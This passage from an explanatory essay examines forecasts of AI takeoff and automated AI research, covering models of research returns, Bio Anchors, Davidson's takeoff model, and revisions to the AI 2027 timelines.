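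With the median inputs, software first doubles in about 11 days, and the next doubling takes only 3% less time. The returns to research effort fall steadily as software nears its limits, and drop below 1 about a sixth of the way there. So in the median case, progress accelerates only mildly before slowing down.

The results are probabilities of compressing years of AI progress into a shorter time. Progress here combines software and compute, so three years of it require six years of software progress. The last column isolates the effect of the initial jump by showing what the probabilities would be if progress then stayed at its new pace. For example, fitting six years of software progress into one year requires at least a sixfold speed-up, and 60% of the assumed range lies above that.

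| Progress compressed | Davidson and Houlden's simulation | Initial jump only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years into 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years into 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years into 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years into 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year probabilities depend almost entirely on the range Davidson and Houlden assumed for the initial jump, because cases where progress later speeds up roughly offset those where it slows down. Acceleration matters for the more extreme outcomes in the last two rows. The 57% therefore depends more on the evidence for the jump, which comes from a few surveys and simple models, than on the evidence for $r$.

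Getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT also took about three years. A similar advance within one year, starting from AI that already matches human experts in AI research, would be a short takeoff by most standards. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. In another version, where AI contributes gradually more before it takes over completely, the chance of compressing three years into one is 59%. The chance of compressing ten years into one rises to 32%, presumably because that version starts with higher returns and more room for improvement.

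### How short can each round of improvement be?

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but it happens in rounds. Researchers find a better method, train a system with it, and put that system to work on the next method. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether growth could ever become infinite in a finite time. (He uses the letter $r$ for $1+\lambda-\beta$, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases as $\lambda/\beta$.)

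He gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one year because the AI researchers now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

This works only because the length of each round shrinks towards zero. If no round can take less than a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and each makes only a finite improvement, so growth can't become infinite, whatever the value of $r$. Ord thinks a minimum round length is very likely. Redesigning the tools around an AI model may take seconds, but better methods for the main phase of training take months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fast loops change only a small part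 of the system, so by themselves they would probably soon run out of improvements.

A minimum generation time prevents software quality from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth can still be faster than exponential and takeoff can still be very short. Suppose each round takes a month and the rounds multiply software quality by 2, then 4, then 8, and so on. After a year, quality would be $2^{78}$ times as high, if no other limit intervened.

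Ord finds a milder course quite plausible, in which each round improves AI by about the same percentage. Progress would start at the rate that human researchers can sustain, speed up as AI shortened the rounds, and settle at a faster but steady rate once the rounds could get no shorter. Eventually progress would level off. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast and never sped it up further, a decade of progress would happen each year.

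Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can now take three months or more, but in the first row of the table of nine doublings, every doubling from the third onwards takes less time than that. Researchers would have to shorten the runs, achieve several doublings in each, or keep improving a model after its main training. Davidson and Houlden tested the first option by requiring that training time halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. In a typical accelerating case, the pace then doubles after every six doublings of software instead of every five. Their probabilities barely changed, as one would expect if the one-year results depend mainly on the initial jump.

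Ord also warns against inferring too much from a brief acceleration. Suppose monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%. If it kept rising by ten percentage points a month, AI would never reach an infinite level in a finite time, although the usual equation would suggest that it would. A few months of slowing growth would not rule out a later explosion either, so measurements of $r$ at one moment are limited evidence about where the process ends.

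### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues define *self-sustaining acceleration* as faster and faster progress in AI capabilities with no growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. The definition doesn't require AI to do all the research, so it is possible to check how close today's systems are. The condition is

$$r \times u \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 is the number of points AI gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. The calculation assumes an $r$ of 1, because efficiency and effort had both been roughly tripling each year. An extra point must then raise research effort by at least 15% (1 divided by 6.5).

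They estimated the actual figure from the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's research staff reported in the company's survey. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, so the gain is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly 12-fold gain. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining over this period, especially since the fourfold figure is probably too high.

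The margin is smaller than it looks, because the threshold depends on $r$. The threshold falls to just under 10% per point if $r$ is 1.6, which is possible if efficiency is growing sixfold a year, and rises to 19% if $r$ is 0.83. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent rate would be 17%, above the 15% threshold. However, the survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the productivity gain and the score come from different models.

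Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

Crossing it might bring only a temporary spurt. Suppose training takes two steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI researchers can improve only the first. A tenfold improvement in that step cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement cuts it to 50.5, and no further improvement in that step can bring the total below 50. AI might also keep getting better at work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, while making much less progress elsewhere. Software progress would accelerate, but the acceleration could stop well short of takeoff.

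### What if AI can do only part of the research?

If people still do some of the work, the loop is weaker. Suppose AI accounts for a share $s$ of research effort, so that a 1% increase in AI labour raises total effort by $s$%, while human effort $H$ stays constant. Then

$$E = H^{1-s}(kA)^{s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_A \propto A^{s\lambda-\beta}$$

and progress accelerates only if $r$ is greater than $1/s$. If AI accounts for half of research effort, $r$ must be above 2. If it accounts for nine-tenths, an $r$ of just over 1.1 is enough. A field with an $r$ of 1.4 would cross the threshold when AI's share reached about 71%, well before full automation.

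This formula assumes that AI labour can always make up for a shortage of people, at least partly. If some tasks are essential and only people can do them, extra AI labour becomes less and less useful, and $s$ falls. By Amdahl's law, research can go 100 times as fast only when AI has taken over at least 99% of the work. To keep doubling the pace every six months, AI would have to take over half of the remaining human work every six months.

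In the economic model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, research tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. But Chan and colleagues point out that there is no good evidence on which tasks these will be or how much they will slow the rest. So the model shows only that partial automation could be enough for explosive growth.

It also lets several weak loops add up to a strong one. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the calculation starts with everything that accumulates: software, data, and the compute for training, experiments and running AI researchers. A matrix records how much a 1% increase in each speeds up the growth of each of the others. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, is above 1.

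With some simplifying assumptions, this amounts to adding the strengths of three feedback loops. In the first, better AI improves software. In the second, better AI raises income, which pays for training compute and data. In the third, that income also pays for experiments and more AI researchers. If the strengths were 0.6, 0.25 and 0.25, no loop would be enough by itself, but the total of 1.1 would be.

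The second and third loops already operate inside AI companies, where better models bring in money for more chips, but both loops depend on factories and power stations that take years to build. They could keep progress accelerating even with an $r$ below 1, though the acceleration would be much more gradual than one driven by software alone.

### Are better minds worth more than extra copies?

All these models treat a more capable AI system as equivalent to several less capable ones. Chan and colleagues share Tadepalli's objection that a crowd of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. An AI system more intelligent than any person might also find some ideas easy that human researchers would never have reached. We can learn little from the record of human research about how many such ideas there are, so progress could be much faster than estimates of $r$ suggest.

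Davidson and Houlden try to allow for this in how they measure software. They count an improvement in ability as one doubling if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would. They then need to know only how many extra researchers a small improvement is equivalent to, not whether any number of ordinary researchers could match a genius. Suppose one step up in ability makes research 1.5 times as fast, as tripling the number of researchers would. Ten such steps make research 58 times as fast, which counts in the model as 59,000 times as many researchers. Adding that many real researchers couldn't produce such a speed-up, but the number is only a unit of measurement. The result is right as long as every further step still makes research 1.5 times as fast.

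It is hard to know how much a gain in training efficiency is worth compared with running more copies of an AI. Davidson and Houlden cite small machine-learning experiments suggesting that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggesting 2.5. They used 2, and this adjustment doubled their median estimate for returns from 0.6 to 1.2. Neither kind of evidence covers minds more capable than the best human researchers. Each step beyond that level could be worth more if new ideas become easy to find, or less if progress depends mainly on waiting for experiments.

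Ord regards models that count only efficiency as roughly a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that helped more. But he doubts that efficiency alone would produce every kind of intelligence. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Without such a check, today's methods might fail even with unlimited computing power. A company could then have billions of AI researchers that all lacked the same ability.

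## What dates have effort-based forecasts given, and how have they fared?

Several forecasters have projected the inputs to AI research and worked out a date from them. The best-known forecast is from 2020, so we can check most of its assumptions against what happened.

### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote the 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, while she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Its method is much like the ditch calculation. The length of the ditch is the computation needed, with 2020 algorithms, to train an AI system with as much impact as the industrial revolution. Larger training runs dig more of the ditch, and better algorithms shorten it.

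Cotra estimated the training computation required mainly from biology. She put the human brain at about $10^{15}$ operations per second and guessed that an equally capable AI system would need ten times as many. Training it would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations for each second that the system must act before it gets useful feedback. The total is therefore about $10^{30}$ operations if feedback takes one second and $10^{36}$ if it takes 12 days. She spread her probabilities over these and other estimates, including the $10^{41}$ operations she attributed to evolution.

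She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach about a billion dollars in 2025 and then double every two years. She assumed that all these trends would eventually level off. Her median date was 2052.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, compares the expected growth in *effective compute* with Epoch AI's later measurements. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

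| Growth per year | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

These differences in growth rate are enough to move the date by a decade. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train, so a target of $10^{36}$ was $10^{13}$ times larger. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it reaches the target in 23 years, or about 2043. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes less than 13 years and arrives in about 2033. The size of the target matters much less, since a target ten times larger adds just under two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate.

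### Did Cotra misjudge effort or progress per unit of effort?

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between expected and observed growth, and computing power accounts for the rest. The computing power portion reflects an error in forecasting effort, since companies put more computing power into training than she expected.

The larger part of the error is harder to attribute, because Cotra never projected the research effort behind better algorithms. She started from Hernandez and Brown's measurement for image recognition, in which the compute needed halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, because researchers had been optimising directly for that test and she doubted that progress towards a far more general system would be as quick. Her forecast therefore combined an effort-based projection for computing power with a projection for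 algorithms based on past rates, and the second did worse. Her adjustment explains only part of the error, since with the 16-month figure effective compute would have grown about 4.7-fold a year, still far below 10.7.

Alexander attributes the miss to algorithms improving faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the best ideas. If he is right, Cotra misjudged progress per unit of effort. But effort alone could also explain the miss. With the $r$ of 0.96 that Ho and Whitfill calculated for OpenAI, research effort growing 31% a year would have produced the 1.3-fold annual gains that Cotra expected, but OpenAI's effort grew 3.2-fold a year. This doesn't prove that effort was the cause, because Ho and Whitfill got their $r$ by dividing the observed progress by the observed effort. A forecaster who measured effort by the number of AI researchers, which grew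 11% a year, would conclude instead that returns were much higher than anyone expected. And if many of the gains appear only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, some of the miss attributed to algorithms was about computing power.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist focused on this in an early critique, arguing that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had entered key growth rates as single values instead of ranges, and that this made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

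Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that correcting two growth rates in Davidson's later version of the model moves its AGI date much earlier, to 2030. He notes that this matches current opinion, but agreement with current opinion doesn't test the model.

### Davidson's model of takeoff

Davidson's 2023 model made two main changes to Bio Anchors. It made improvements in chips and algorithms depend on research spending, using the law of motion that economists apply to other technologies, whereas Cotra had assumed set rates per year. It also let AI systems do part of the research before they could do all of it. The median date for AGI moved ten years earlier, to 2043.

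The model also forecast the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson guessed that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. His probabilities for the time between them, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, were as follows.

| Time from 20% to 100% | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research only | Whole economy, if AGI is easier to train |
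|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The first two columns of probabilities assume that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take about $10^{36}$ operations, and the last column assumes $10^{31}$. Takeoff is slower when measured by AI research alone because Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do 20% of the tasks in the economy, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research and speeding up its own development.

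The error in the growth rate affects forecasts of how long takeoff lasts as well as when it starts, so a forecaster who corrects only the start date would still expect too long a takeoff. At 3.6-fold a year, effective compute takes 7.2 years to grow 10,000-fold. Davidson's simulations suggested that help from AI would shorten takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, which brings this to 2.9 years, close to his median. The match is partly luck, since his model also lets spending surge. At the observed 10.7-fold a year, the same calculation gives about a year and a half.

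Nobody can yet check the forecasts of how long takeoff will last. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before other work, and that looks right so far. Anthropic's AI systems now complete about a quarter of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision, while AI's effects on the wider economy remain small.

GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI published in 2025, calculates how much investors would choose to spend if they foresaw the profits from automation, whereas Davidson assumed how fast spending would rise. With GATE's default settings, investors would already be spending far more than they actually are. Either real investors are more doubtful about those profits than the ones in the model, or they can't build that quickly. Epoch AI intended GATE for exploring scenarios, not for predicting a date.

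### AI 2027 and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI automates all coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later because they thought a long delay was possible.

Effort from AI enters the scenario through a multiplier on research speed. It compares the pace of algorithmic progress with AI's help to the pace without it, so at a multiplier of 10, a month of work yields ten months of algorithmic progress. Overall progress speeds up by less because it also depends on computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* puts the share of recent progress due to algorithms at about half. If $m$ is the multiplier and $c$ is the growth of computing power relative to its usual rate, then

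$$\text{overall speed-up} = \tfrac{1}{2}m + \tfrac{1}{2}c$$

With a multiplier of 10, AI improves five times as fast as usual if computing power doesn't grow, and 5.5 times as fast if computing power keeps growing normally.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since changed its dates several times. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median for the *Automated Coder* earlier, from late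 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

By August the group had a new method, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain with a simple formula. *Uplift* is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. If uplift minus 1 doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

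$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

where $u$ is uplift now and $U$ is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 for $u$, 20 for $U$ and five months for $d$, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. The answer depends heavily on $u$, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in April, and starting from 4 gives September 2027. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029.

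Lifland and colleagues also projected dates from METR's time horizon and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found mildly encouraging. This agreement was weak evidence because the same people had chosen the inputs for all three, and they changed their minds within three months.

### The November 2026 revision

The change came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (If the causes multiply, AI's contribution is $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74.)

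Speeding up overall progress 1.7 times requires a much larger increase in research labour. By the formula above, if computing power grows at its normal rate, algorithms must improve 2.4 times as fast as usual. That takes about five times as much labour if algorithmic progress rises with labour to the power 0.55, the figure in one of Tadepalli's models.

The November update reports that all its authors now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder alone was January 2030.

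Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the group's own model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and in those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. That date deserves little weight, since it comes from the few runs with extreme settings, and the group couldn't establish why the model had been wrong. Their simpler projections gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

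The speed-up itself is also uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so AI's contribution could be a factor of anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4, even if its 80% share is right. In August, the group judged that uplift was well behind the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas the speed-up estimated in November was five months ahead of it. Anthropic's research may really have accelerated that sharply, but part of the change probably came from estimating the speed-up differently.

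Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people updated too much. Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, which few of those researchers would accept. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the latest models. Tadepalli estimates that this implies each researcher works about 1.3 times as fast, and that overall progress is only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

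OpenAI's question compared the latest models with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI, so the total benefit should be larger than this figure. Tadepalli agrees that the true figure is probably higher, but not by much. The objection still seems strong, because people find it easier to judge what they would give up than to say how many times faster they work.

Tadepalli also points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. METR's result provides no evidence on whether progress will stall later for lack of data from fields where answers are hard to check. So even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, the rest of takeoff could take much longer.

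Others moved their dates too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions, reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. The survey also includes many sceptics.

Davidson guessed that AI would be making AI research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast by the time it could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, which is when takeoff begins by his definition. If a 1.7-fold speed-up is right, either that point has been reached, or the automation of AI research is even further ahead of the rest of the economy than he expected.

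### Do capability trends give the same dates?

A simpler method is to extrapolate the trend in a measure of AI ability. AI systems reached a time horizon of three hours at 80% reliability in April 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). A horizon of one month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, is 5.8 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, as METR's main measure has since 2023, it will reach one month in about May 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it will take until the second half of 2029.

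These dates overlap with those from the AI Futures Project's August model, which is expected as long as research inputs keep growing as they did when the trend formed. The effort-based date should be earlier if AI begins to supply much more research effort, and later if growth in staff and computing power slows and AI doesn't make up for it.

The November update's full model, which includes the speed-up from AI automating research, predicted a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. Extending recent gains in research skill, with no further speed-up from automation, gave July or September 2027. Automation explains only part of this five-to-seven-month gap, because the two forecasts also start from different levels of skill.

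Trend extrapolation also needs a target, and it isn't clear which time horizon would be enough. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures team guessed serious self-improvement would start at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months. Lifland and colleagues doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder. They prefer uplift partly because it is easier to say what level would be enough. But uplift is harder to measure than time horizon, so a forecaster who uses it gets a clearer target but is less sure of the current level.

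### How have the forecasts scored?

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public were furthest off, while experts did better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well.

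The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from over a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He also predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

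Forecasts for a single year did better. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they predicted 62% and models scored 82%. There they underestimated progress, as Todd did.

We can't tell whether most of these misses came from effort or from progress per unit of effort, because the forecasters predicted a score without recording how much effort they expected. Todd says it wasn't clear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd forecast a rate between the old one and the new one, but the new rate continued. More computing power for reinforcement learning and for running models probably drove much of that faster progress, which suggests that the miss was partly due to effort growing more than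 expected. Revenue growth also supports this. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

*AI 2027* predicted both money and capabilities, so its errors about effort can be roughly separated from its errors about progress per unit of effort. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Yet Todd notes that events overall had moved only 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Revenue is a poor measure of effort, since companies also spend investors' money and use many of their chips to serve customers. But if revenue is a fair guide here, *AI 2027* underestimated effort and overestimated progress per unit of effort. These errors would have partly cancelled, which helps explain why it was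 among the most accurate forecasts Todd examined.

Forecasters did get the wider economy right. Most expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none.

### What if inputs slow before takeoff begins?

The main argument for later dates is that research inputs can't keep growing at their recent rates. Rapid growth in inputs produces a lot of progress each year, so takeoff is most likely to begin while that growth lasts. If it hasn't begun by the time growth slows, the remaining progress will take much longer.

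This argument appears even in forecasts with early dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in February 2026 that they expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, which would delay progress if automation is ignored. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that the slowdown OpenAI projects in its computing budget would delay AI that can do month-long tasks by four years, to 2033. Davidson gave a 40% chance that takeoff would last more than five years, partly because the share of the world's chips that companies devote to training has been growing and can't do so for ever. So a slowdown that comes after takeoff begins could make it last longer.

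The August forecasts for the Automated Coder have long tails for similar reasons.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Halstead also gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If 2030 arrives without an Automated Coder, half of Halstead's remaining probability lies before January 2035, so the median moves there, five years away. If 2035 also passes without one, the median moves to 2050, another 15 years away. The expected remaining wait grows as time passes, partly because growth in inputs slows and partly because Halstead widened the range to allow for unknown errors in the model. A long delay would itself be evidence that the problem is harder than it looked.

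Replying to readers of the Bio Anchors retrospective, Alexander guessed that a collapse in investment would delay progress by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy the failed companies' data centres and hire their researchers. One reader answered that companies would also stop building new chip factories, so the number of chips added each year would stay about constant. A stock of chips that had been growing 3.3-fold a year would then grow by only 70% in the first year, 41% in the second and 29% in the third. Alexander's guess therefore seems plausible for a brief crash but too small for a lasting one.

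The usual reply to the slow case is that AI labour will make up for slower growth in staff and computing power. If that slower growth halved the pace of progress, and AI's help multiplied it by 1.7, progress would continue at 85% of its old rate, and further automation could soon make up the remaining 15%. With the multiplier of 1.1 that Tadepalli derived from OpenAI's survey, progress would continue at only 55% of its old rate.

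Both figures assume that AI would help just as much with fewer new chips, which is doubtful. Automated researchers run on the same chips as the experiments they design. If Tadepalli is right that growth in experiment compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, a chip slowdown would remove some of the speed-up that is supposed to compensate for it. Better algorithms would still let a fixed stock of chips support more automated researchers each year. AI labour is therefore more likely to make up for a chip slowdown if research is already largely automated by then than if people are still doing most of it.
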